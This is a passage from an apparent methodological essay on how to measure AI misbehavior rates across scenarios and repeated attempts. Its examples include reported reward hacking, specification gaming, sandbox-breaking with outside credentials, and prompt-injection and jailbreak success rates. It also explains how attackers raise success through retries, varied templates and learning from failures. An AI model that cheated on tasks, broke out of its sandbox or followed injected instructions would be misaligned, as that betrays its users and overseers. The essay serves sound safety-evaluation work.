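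GPT-5.4's highest category rate is more than three times its average, and its lowest is zero. All of Gemma's cheating came from one of the four equally weighted categories, so its highest rate is four times its average, the largest ratio possible with four categories.

The averages are also a poor guide to choosing a model. Gemini's average is more than twice that of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 exploited bugs 3.5 times as often as Gemini. Someone who wants an agent to work in buggy code, where it can't reach any secret files, would have reason to prefer Gemini despite its worse average.

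Each category's rate is itself an average over several games. Each model played five games with bugs, five times each, so GPT-5.4's 28% is 7 runs out of 25. It might have cheated once or twice in every game, or in all five runs of one game and two runs of another. Roth and colleagues report wide variation between games within a category, partly because some bugs were easier to find.

They also found that cheating can cluster within a single scenario. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Ten games in one run are therefore not ten independent samples of a scenario. To estimate p_i, testers have to start each sample fresh or count the whole series as one sample.

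*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight more varied settings. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In another, an agent had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass the check by inventing a summary of it. A third asked for code that would pass a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Every model exploited at least some of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average exploitation rate, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, but the ranking of the settings by exploitation rate differed from model to model.

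Averages also hid differences between settings in what made the behavior more or less common. The study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, a form of training that rewards a model for solving problems. The rate of exploitation rose by 43% on average in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding settings. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but had much less effect in the settings with faulty tests. More reasoning raised every model's average rate but lowered each model's rate in at least one setting.

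A breakdown by setting can still average over many scenarios. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the identical sales prompt 100 times for each result, but used 80 different problems in each of the settings with faulty tests. A rate of 30% in the sales setting would estimate that prompt's elicitation probability, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%, but a different set of invalid sales might give a very different rate. We would learn more about such problems in general from a 30% rate over 80 problems, but less about any one of them.

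Two of the eight figures are differences between two rates, not shares of bad samples. In the customer service setting, the agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the measure is how much more often it withholds the link from hostile customers than from friendly ones. No single conversation can show this preference. Negative differences also count as zero, so a model that treats both groups alike will still tend to score above zero by chance. Averaging these scores with the shares of faked summaries and invalid sales therefore gives a number that has no clear meaning as a probability.

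Cheating rates can vary even more between tests than between settings within a test. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models from their Terminal Bench study on two other reward-hacking tests. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating because each task's tests contradict its instructions, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, none cheated more than 2% of the time. With the general warning, the same four models opened the planted files in 11.8% to 25.0% of runs. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

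### Picking the worst scenario afterwards

A critic can quote the worst number in a per-scenario breakdown, and some scenario will often look bad by chance alone. If testers sample Model A ten times in each of 100 scenarios, there is about an 80% chance that at least one scenario will show two or more bad samples. A critic could then announce that the model misbehaves 20% of the time in that scenario, ten times its true rate of 2%.

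Testers can check such a claim by sampling the scenario again. Model A's rate will fall back to about 2%, while the rate in either of Model B's two bad scenarios will stay at 100%. Before seeing any results, testers can also name the scenarios that matter most.

Even when testers report only the average, they can still lower it by choosing to add easy scenarios. If they add 100 scenarios in which Model B never misbehaves, its rate drops from 2% to 1%, even though it is just as dangerous in the two scenarios where it always misbehaves.

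A better remedy is to publish the number of samples for each scenario and how many of them showed misbehavior. Testers who keep their scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them can still publish these counts.

A shorter alternative is the share of all bad samples that comes from the worst tenth of scenarios. Its true value is 10% for Model A and 100% for Models B and C. This share shows that Model C's misbehavior is concentrated, which its intraclass correlation of 0.09 obscured, but it doesn't distinguish Model C from Model B. The average rate of misbehavior within the worst tenth does, at 20% for Model B and 10% for Model C.

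Taking few samples per scenario can badly distort this share. Model A's 100 scenarios are all equally risky, but with ten samples each, most show no misbehavior. The ten that look worst by chance will contain about 58% of its bad samples. To avoid this, testers can use half of each scenario's samples to pick the worst tenth of scenarios and the other half to measure their share. Model A then gets the correct share of about 10%, and Model B still gets 100%. But Model C gets only about 45%, because five samples per scenario miss more than half of its risky scenarios, and only taking more samples per scenario will fix that.

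In the Terminal Bench study, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 49 of 439 completed runs, which were spread almost evenly over five prompts. The prompt without a warning accounted for 30 of the 49 (61%), and the two most specific prompts accounted for none. The overall rate of 11.2% is not close to any of the five prompts' rates, which were 34.5%, 15.9%, 5.7%, 0% and 0%.

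## The per-scenario rate and its competing definitions

Testers can report the share of scenarios in which a model misbehaves, rather than an average over all samples. They then have to decide whether a scenario counts if, say, three of its ten samples were bad. The share has no definite meaning until they state this criterion.

A per-scenario rate can leave a lot unspecified, as a figure from November 2026 shows. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

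The article doesn't give the number of samples per scenario. If Anthropic ran each scenario once, the per-sample rate was also 3.1%. If it ran each one ten times and counted every scenario with at least one bad sample, the per-sample rate was between 0.31% and 3.1%. If it instead counted only scenarios in which all ten samples were bad, the per-sample rate could have been as high as 90%, because each of the other scenarios might have had nine bad samples. The comparison between the two models is easier to trust, as long as Anthropic used the same criterion and the same number of samples for both.

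### Four criteria

A scenario might count as showing misbehavior if:

- at least one of its k samples is bad;
- its elicitation probability p_i is above some threshold t;
- most of its k samples are bad;
- all k of its samples are bad.

The threshold criterion applies to a scenario's underlying probability of a bad sample, p_i, while the other criteria apply to the k samples actually drawn. For those other criteria, the expected per-scenario rate is the average of the scenarios' chances of meeting the criterion. A scenario's chance is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k for at least one bad sample, p_i^k for all k bad, and the binomial probability of more than k/2 bad samples for a majority.

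The three invented models have very different results under these criteria. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.02 in all 100 scenarios, model B has a probability of 1 in two scenarios, and model C has a probability of 0.1 in ten.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bad sample in 10 | 18.3% | 2% | 6.5% |
| p_i above 1% | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| p_i above 5% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
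| p_i above 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| At least 6 bad samples in 10 | about 0% | 2% | about 0% |
| All 10 samples bad | about 0% | 2% | about 0% |

Each of the three models is the worst by at least one criterion. Model A has the most scenarios with at least one bad sample in ten, Model C has the most with an elicitation probability above 5%, and only Model B has any above 50%. Someone who chose the criterion after seeing the results could make any model look worst, so testers should choose it beforehand.

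Model B's rate is 2% in every row because its elicitation probabilities are all 0 or 1. The criteria give different results only for scenarios in which a model misbehaves in some samples but not others.

### How the rate depends on the number of samples

With one sample per scenario, "at least one", "most" and "all" mean the same thing, and each gives the per-sample rate. As k grows, the rates they give diverge.

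Under the at-least-one criterion, extra samples can only add scenarios to the count, so Model A's rate rises from 18.3% with ten samples per scenario to 86.7% with 100. With still more samples it approaches 100%, because every scenario has some chance of producing misbehavior. Interpreting such a rate therefore requires knowing k, the number of samples per scenario. The rate equals the any-of-k rate for retries, averaged over scenarios.

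Under the all-of-k criterion, each additional sample can only remove scenarios from the count, so the rate falls toward the share of scenarios in which the model always misbehaves. Under the "most" criterion, the rate approaches the share of scenarios with an elicitation probability above 50%.

The share of scenarios above a threshold doesn't depend on k, but testers need enough samples to estimate each p_i. With ten samples per scenario, a single bad one makes the observed rate 10%, which is above a 5% threshold. Comparing observed rates with that threshold is then equivalent to using the at-least-one criterion, and would put 18.3% of Model A's scenarios above the threshold when the true figure is zero. With 100 samples per scenario, testers would get about 1.5% for Model A and 9.4% for Model C, close to the true 0% and 10%.

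Scenarios near the threshold need more samples. To estimate a p_i near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 385 samples of that scenario. With ten samples, the margin is about 31 points. The number of samples required may explain why published tests tend to count samples rather than apply a threshold, although Jones and colleagues use one in their forecasting study.

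### Anthropic's browser test

In May 2026, Anthropic published per-sample and per-scenario rates side by side in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the testing report that accompanied the model's release. The test used 129 web environments in which the model encountered a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in a page to make an agent do something its user never asked for. Professional attackers had developed the injections, and a program checked whether each one worked. Each environment got ten attempts, and a scenario counted toward the per-scenario rate if at least one attempt succeeded.

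| | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 62.8% | 31.5% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 46.5% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.7, thinking | 78.3% | 40.0% | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.7, no thinking | 74.2% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 76.0% | 50.7% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
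| Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | 76.7% | 47.3% | 30.2% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview, thinking | 14.0% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Mythos Preview, no thinking | 10.8% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

With thinking on (the model reasons in writing before it acts) and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and 62.8% of scenarios had at least one success. If attempts had had a 31.5% chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts would have produced at least one success in about 98% of scenarios. Instead, the model resisted all ten attempts in more than a third of scenarios, so its failures were concentrated in the rest.

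Dividing the attempt rate by the scenario rate gives the average success rate within the scenarios that had any successes. The result is approximate here because Anthropic left out attempts in which the model never saw the injection. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, the average is 50% without safeguards and 13% with them. The safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by a factor of 63 but the share of affected scenarios by a factor of only 16. In the five scenarios where attacks still succeeded, they typically did so once in ten attempts.

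VentureBeat explained both measures but led with the 31.5%, and wrote that the rate without safeguards had dropped with each generation of models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. That is true when counting attempts, but when counting scenarios, Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6, at 78.3% against 76.0%. The difference is three scenarios and could easily be chance. The test was also harder on Opus 4.7, because the attackers had developed their injections against that model and Anthropic reused them on the others.

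With safeguards on, the two measures also rank Opus 4.8 with thinking and Mythos Preview without thinking in opposite orders. At least one attack succeeded in each of five scenarios against Opus 4.8 and four against Mythos Preview, but the share of attempts that succeeded was five times as high against Mythos Preview.

These figures also allow a rough comparison under the "most" criterion. If all ten attempts counted in every scenario, the rate is at least 2.3% for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had about 32 successful attacks in its four scenarios, so at least three of them must have had more successes than failures. Opus 4.8 had six or seven successes across five scenarios, with at least one in each, so no scenario can have had more than three.

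### Later results and longer tests

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it reported only the share of attempts that succeeded in an earlier version of the browser test, which was 1.4% with the newest safeguards. An attacker had 100 attempts per environment, but readers couldn't tell whether the successes came from many environments or a few.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic kept both measures and gave the scenario results as counts. With thinking on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded was similar, at 11 of 129 for Opus 5 and 9 of 129 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 had about 48 successful attacks across its 11 scenarios, while Sonnet 5 had 12 across its nine, so attacks succeeded far more often in the scenarios where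 Opus 5 was vulnerable.

The same card shows why k matters. Attacks against Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded at least once in 23 of 40 coding scenarios (57.5%). The rate in the browser test was similar, at 62.8%, but the browser attacker had ten attempts per scenario and the coding attacker had 200. Only 7.03% of the coding attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% in the browser. Ten attempts picked at random from each coding scenario's 200 would have included a success in at most about 42% of scenarios.

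A third test, in which the models operated a computer through its graphical interface, had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. The May card lists the results for Opus 4.8 with thinking under "1 attempt" (7.14%) and "200 attempts" (50.0%). The July card lists the same results under "attempts" (7.14%) and "scenarios" (7/14). The results match because a per-scenario rate that counts a scenario if at least one of its 200 attempts succeeds is an any-of-200 rate.

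When Anthropic added safeguards in this test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios with at least one success rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic attributes the rise to a single scenario, which had no successes in 200 attempts without safeguards and one with them. The test has so few scenarios that one rare success raises the per-scenario rate by seven percentage points. A stricter criterion would not count this scenario, because its success rate was only 0.5%.

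The computer-use attacker also refined its attack as it went, so its 200 attempts were not repeated samples with one fixed elicitation probability. Reporting whether such an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts still makes sense. The "most" and "all" criteria make less sense, because they would count the attacker's early experiments against the attack it finally found.

### Requiring every attempt to succeed

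In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, argue for the all-of-k criterion. They study jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and object that the usual attack success rate treats a prompt that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works every time. They propose counting a prompt as successful only if all k evaluations result in a harmful verdict.

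The expected rate is then the mean of p_i^k. It falls as k grows because any probability between 0 and 1 shrinks when raised to a higher power. Model A's rate drops from 2% at k = 1 to 0.04% at k = 2, while Model B's stays at 2%. The criterion is very strict for large k, since a prompt that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

Monteuuis and colleagues give an example in which a judge labels ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful and always get that label, while three are borderline and get it half the time. One round of judging can give a success rate from 70% to 100%, with an average of 85%. Requiring two harmful labels out of two lowers the expected rate to 77.5%, and requiring ten out of ten lowers it to almost exactly 70%. If one harmful label in ten were enough, the expected rate would be almost 100%.

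The experiments tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of method, model and judge compared. With the most successful method, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the methods stayed the same under the stricter criterion.

However, Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole decline to randomness in the judge. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it no longer labeled at random, the rate didn't fall at all. The drops therefore don't show that the attacks themselves were unstable. In effect, the p_i in this experiment is the chance that the judge calls a response harmful, not the chance that the model gives a harmful response.

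Monteuuis and colleagues also tried a stricter filter for producing jailbreaks, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This raised the share of prompts that later passed all ten evaluations by 12 to 30 points, so some prompts that passed the looser filter evidently did so by luck. But the same kind of judge did the filtering, and they attribute the gain partly to removing borderline responses, so it is unclear how often a jailbreak works on one attempt and fails on the next.

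The size of the experiment is uncertain too. The paper mentions 1,000 prompts in one place and a set of ten in another. With ten prompts, a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. The experiment also included no commercial models, which usually have additional filters.

They describe success rates from a single evaluation as biased upward, which is right if the aim is to measure how many prompts work every time. If the aim is to measure the average chance of a harmful verdict, using only one evaluation per prompt doesn't bias the result.

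If the noise comes from the judge, a majority vote usually works better than unanimity. Suppose a judge recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Of ten verdicts on such a response, at least six will be correct 99.8% of the time, but all ten will be correct only 35% of the time. Testers can label each sample by majority vote and then choose a separate criterion for the scenario.

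### Possible failures and dependable ones

The at-least-one criterion is useful for finding scenarios in which the model can fail, however rarely. If a single failure would be a disaster, a scenario with one bad sample in 200 should be counted, and testers can read that sample to find out what went wrong. But the criterion gives that scenario the same weight as one in which the model fails every time, and the number of scenarios counted depends on how many samples the testers draw.

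The "most" and "all" criteria identify failures that happen reliably. An attacker with only one chance at each victim needs an attack that works reliably. Developers also find reliable failures easier to fix, because they can reproduce them easily and check a repair quickly. Ten clean samples after a repair are strong evidence that it worked if the scenario used to go wrong nine times in ten, but not if it went wrong once in 200, because ten clean samples would then turn up 95% of the time without any repair.

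A low rate under either criterion is no reason to call a model safe. Model A scores almost zero on both, although it can misbehave in every scenario.

A model behaves well in all ten samples of a scenario only if none of them is bad. A company that wants to show that its model dependably resists attacks therefore has to report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 with thinking and safeguards resisted all ten attempts in 96.1% of scenarios, so at least one attempt succeeded in the other 3.9%.

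If testers publish each scenario's count of bad samples, readers can also apply their own criterion. The roughly 406 successful attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards could have been about five in each of the 81 affected scenarios, or ten in 36 of them and one in each of the other 45. The all-of-ten rate would be zero in the first case and 28% in the second, although the two percentages that Anthropic published would be the same in both.

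## The chance of at least one occurrence in k tries

The any-of-k rate is the chance that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeds at least once, or that a company running an agent a thousand times a day has at least one accident that day. It depends on the elicitation probabilities, on whether the tries repeat one scenario or cover many, and on whether the result of one try affects the next.

### Independent tries on one scenario

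If a scenario has elicitation probability p, one sample is clean with probability 1 − p. Suppose the tries are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances in the others. Then all k samples are clean with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one bad sample is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one bad sample is 1% with one try, 9.6% with ten, 63.4% with 100 and 99.996% with 1,000. As long as k × p is well below 1, the chance is close to k × p, so ten tries are nearly ten times as risky as one. After that it grows more slowly, because more of the bad samples go to people who have already had one. A hundred tries produce one bad sample on average, but 37% of people who try 100 times will see none, and 26% will see two or more.

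### Retries and fresh draws

With more than one scenario, "any-of-k rate" can mean two different quantities, depending on whether the k tries are *retries* or *fresh draws*. Someone who resends a request after a refusal is making retries. A company whose agent does a hundred different jobs is making fresh draws, because each job is a new scenario from the whole range of its work.

For retries, the chance depends on the person's scenario, so the overall rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all scenarios. For fresh draws, the chance of a bad result on each try is the mean elicitation probability m, so the rate is 1 − (1 − m)^k.

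The three invented models show how much the two can differ. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.02 in all 100 scenarios, Model B has two scenarios with a probability of 1, and Model C has ten with a probability of 0.1.

| | One try | 10 retries | 10 fresh draws | 100 retries | 100 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 2% | 86.7% |
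| Model C | 1% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 63.4% |

If someone picks one scenario at random and retries it with Model B, there is a 2% chance that the scenario is a bad one. If it isn't, no number of retries will produce misbehavior. If they draw a new scenario each time instead, each try has a 2% chance of picking a bad one. Model B is therefore the safest of the three models over 100 retries of one scenario. Over 100 fresh draws, it is as bad as Model A, and Model C is the safest.

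A fresh draw can repeat an earlier scenario. A user who instead tries each of the 100 scenarios once is certain to see Model B misbehave and has a 65.1% chance of seeing Model C misbehave. The chance for Model A stays at 86.7%.

The fresh-draw rate depends only on the average m, so testers can estimate it from one sample per scenario. The retry rate also depends on how the p_i vary, and estimating that variation requires more than one sample per scenario.

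### Why retries find less than fresh draws

In the table, the retry rate is never higher than the fresh-draw rate. This holds for any set of elicitation probabilities. The proof uses *Jensen's inequality*, which states that for a convex function (one whose graph curves upward), the mean of its values is at least as large as its value at the mean.

The chance of k clean samples, f(p) = (1 − p)^k, is such a function. Its second derivative is k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2), which is never negative for p between 0 and 1. Jensen's inequality then gives

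mean of (1 − p_i)^k ≥ (1 − m)^k.

The left side is the chance that k retries are all clean, and the right side is the chance that k fresh draws are all clean. So k retries are no more likely than k fresh draws to include a bad sample. The two chances are equal if k = 1 or all the p_i are the same.

For two tries, the mean of (1 − p_i)² equals (1 − m)² + Var(p_i), so the fresh-draw rate exceeds the retry rate by exactly the variance between scenarios. For Model B, two fresh draws give 3.96% and two retries give 2%, a difference of 1.96 percentage points, which matches the model's between-scenario variance of 0.0196. The retry rate is lower because retries in a bad scenario tend to produce more than one bad sample, and only one of them counts.

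As k grows, (1 − p_i)^k approaches zero in every scenario where p_i is above zero, and stays at 1 where p_i is zero. The retry rate therefore approaches the share of scenarios with p_i above zero, which is 100% for Model A, 2% for Model B and 10% for Model C. The fresh-draw rate approaches 100% for any model that ever misbehaves.

This limit isn't very informative for a real language model. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the operator's software excludes the least likely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing in any scenario. Nearly every model would then score 100% with unlimited retries, so the rate is useful only for a number of tries that somebody could actually make.

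### Estimating the rate from a limited number of samples

Testers don't know p_i. They have n samples of a scenario, of which c are bad. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p_i gives a result that is too low on average when k is above 1.

Chen and colleagues (2021) dealt with the same problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where the event of interest was a success. They had a model write several programs for each programming problem, and wanted the chance that at least one of k programs would pass the problem's tests, a measure known as *pass@k*. Their estimator is

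1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no bad one.

Suppose one of ten samples is bad and the tester wants the any-of-5 rate. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, 126 leave out the bad one, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 0.50. Putting c/n = 0.1 into the formula instead gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

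A tester who sees one bad sample in ten doesn't know that p is 0.1, the value for which the simpler estimate of 0.41 would be exactly right. If p is 0.1, ten samples will include no bad ones 35% of the time, and both methods will then give an estimate of zero. To be right on average, an estimator has to make up for those zeros with estimates above the true value in other cases. If testers repeated the experiment many times with p = 0.1, the pass@k estimates would average 0.41, the true value, while the simpler estimates would average only 0.35. Jensen's inequality explains this bias too, because 1 − (1 − x)^k curves downward, so random variation in c/n lowers the average estimate.

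Averaging the estimates over scenarios gives the retry rate. When k = n, a scenario's estimate is 1 if any of its samples are bad and 0 otherwise, which is the at-least-one criterion for a per-scenario rate. The same counts also give the rate for every smaller k, but not for k above n, so ten samples per scenario don't give an any-of-100 rate. The estimator also doesn't correct for a judge's errors, which accumulate as k grows.

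### The formula against published attack results

Anthropic's system cards report how often prompt injections (instructions hidden in material an agent reads) succeed at different numbers of attempts. A reader can use the one-attempt rate to calculate the rate for k independent attempts that are equally likely to succeed, then compare it with the published rate for k attempts. The reader first has to know what counted as an "attempt", because the tests used several kinds of attacker.

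Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. For its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, it selected attacks that had worked on several models. Each attempt uses one of these attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

The Decoder doesn't say which of two charts in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card these figures come from. One chart for this benchmark covers only hidden instructions, and the other also includes attacks by the user. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic corrected grading errors, left out attacks by users and gave Opus 4.5 a rate of only 16.5% at 100 attempts, so the 63% is a poor measure of how well Opus 4.5 resists hidden instructions. The three older figures can still show how success grew with the number of attempts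 if they come from the same chart, although the grading errors may have distorted the pattern.

For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios. These attacks had also worked on several models.

The other tests use different attackers. For the browser test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a program to generate ten different attack texts for each of 389 scenarios. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks and is allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

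In the table below, the fourth column is calculated from the second with the independence formula. The last column shows how many independent attempts would produce the reported rate.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts (k) | If equal and independent | Reported | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older attack pool | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 8.5 |
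| Opus 4.5, older attack pool | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer attack pool | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% | 7 |
| Opus 4.8, newer attack pool | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | 11 |
| Opus 5, newer attack pool | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.4% | 10 | 48.4% | 18.8% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | 8 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 70 |
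| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% | 14 |

The reported rate is below the calculated one in every row, but the evidence is much stronger in some rows than in others. For Opus 5 and the newer attack pool, the 0.2% rate could have been anything from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, so the calculated rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%. If Anthropic ran each attack once, 0.2% is also only about two successes. The gap between the calculated 3.0% and the reported 2.0% could easily be chance.

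The result for Opus 4.6 in computer use could not have come from independent attempts with the same chance of success in every scenario. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%), and all 200 failed in the other three. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a given scenario would have been about 1 in 10^17.

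Shade had about 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts against Opus 5, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Its success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. An attacker who picked one scenario at random and tried it 200 times would therefore have about a 7% chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead picked a scenario at random for each of the 200 attempts, the chance would be about 66%.

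### How k changes the comparison between models

Because the retry rate levels off, a difference between two models can disappear as k grows. On the computer-use test with thinking on, Anthropic found that 28.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6, but both models had a retry rate of 78.6% at 200 attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41.8% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 19.0% without it, but the retry rate at 200 attempts was 92.9% either way.

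The ratio between two models' rates can also change with k. On the newer attack pool, Anthropic describes GPT-5.6 Sol as ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked, which is true at 15 attempts. At one attempt, the rates are 3.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of at least 12 after allowing for rounding. Additional safeguards may affect both ratios, because the Claude models ran without any, while the other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have included some.

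Testers should therefore fix k in advance, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

### Heterogeneity and near-duplicate attempts

Differences between scenarios are enough to explain the older results for Opus 4.5. Suppose that no attack in the pool worked in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after 100, almost exactly the reported figures. A smoother spread of probabilities, such as a Beta distribution, fits less well. One that matched the first two figures would give about 85% after 100 attempts.

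That match doesn't prove that scenarios were the cause, because similarity between attempts can have the same effect. Suppose that in one scenario, 10% of attack templates always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks a new template at random for each of ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who picks a single template at random and rewords it ten times has only a 10% chance, even though both have a 10% success rate per attempt. Rewording the same template is like retrying the same scenario.

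Near-duplicates are probably common in pools like Gray Swan's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition on which the newer benchmark builds, where 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so two texts that differed by one character both stayed in the data. A pool selected for attacks that work on many models may contain many variants of the same few ideas.

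Attackers also differ in skill. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. If one attacker in a group of ten succeeds in 10% of attempts and the other nine never succeed, the average success rate is 1%. If every attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. But a randomly chosen member of this group has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, however many times they try.

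At temperature zero, sending the same prompt again usually produces the same response or a very similar one, so 100 tries may reveal little more than one.

### Attackers who learn from failures

An attacker can also do better than the formula implies by learning from failed attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, so that the tenth attempt has a 10% chance. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43.5%. Using the first attempt's 1% in the formula would give only 9.6%.

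An attacker can also improve the odds by not repeating failed texts. If one of 100 attack texts works, an attacker who picks a text at random each time has a 63.4% chance of finding it in 100 attempts, while one who never repeats a text is certain to find it.

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes against each model in the competition rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The success rate therefore stayed about the same throughout, with no overall sign of learning. Individual participants may still have improved. They could switch between models and scenarios at any time, and the organizers released scenarios in waves, so people who had learned to beat one scenario may have moved on to a harder one.

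The competition's success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The 3.2% rate is the right one for calculating the chance of success in k tries, because the attackers discarded most of their failures before submitting. It may be slightly too low, since a successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

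Shade is designed to learn, but the published averages can hide any improvement across attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card gives 17.8% as the rate for "1 attempt", but this must be an average over many attempts, because one attempt in each of 14 scenarios could not produce that figure. If Shade improves as it goes, its success rate on a true first attempt is lower than this average.

The invented attacker's chance of success rises from 1% to 10% over ten attempts, with an average of 5.5%. Putting that average into the independence formula gives 43.2%, almost the same as the true 43.5%. Comparing the true figure with the formula's result would therefore show no sign of learning if the formula used the average chance, but a large effect if it used the chance on the first attempt.

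The formula can even overestimate the chance of success when an attacker finds a working attack and repeats it. Suppose an attacker's first 100 attempts on a scenario fail, then the attacker finds a text that works every time and uses it for another 100. Half of all attempts succeed, so the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success within ten tries, although the first success came on attempt 101.

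### Limits that hold for any kind of dependence

Even if the tries aren't independent, the any-of-k rate must lie between the average success rate per try and k times that average. It equals the lower limit if the tries always succeed or fail together, and the upper limit if no two tries succeed in the same series. For the older attack pool, these limits put the rate for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 between 4.7% and 47%.

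When k × p is small, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is close to its upper limit, k × p. At a rate of 0.2% per try, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries can't exceed 3.0%, and the formula for independent tries gives the same figure to one decimal place. An attacker who learns from earlier tries can exceed 3.0% only by raising the average rate per try.

That average applies only to the attackers who took part in the test. On an earlier version of the computer-use test, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade. Anthropic reports that 28.0% of this version's attempts succeeded against the same model, and that the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

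Outside a test, the number of tries may depend on their results, because failed attacks can give the attacker away. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection and that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they face. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability d. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

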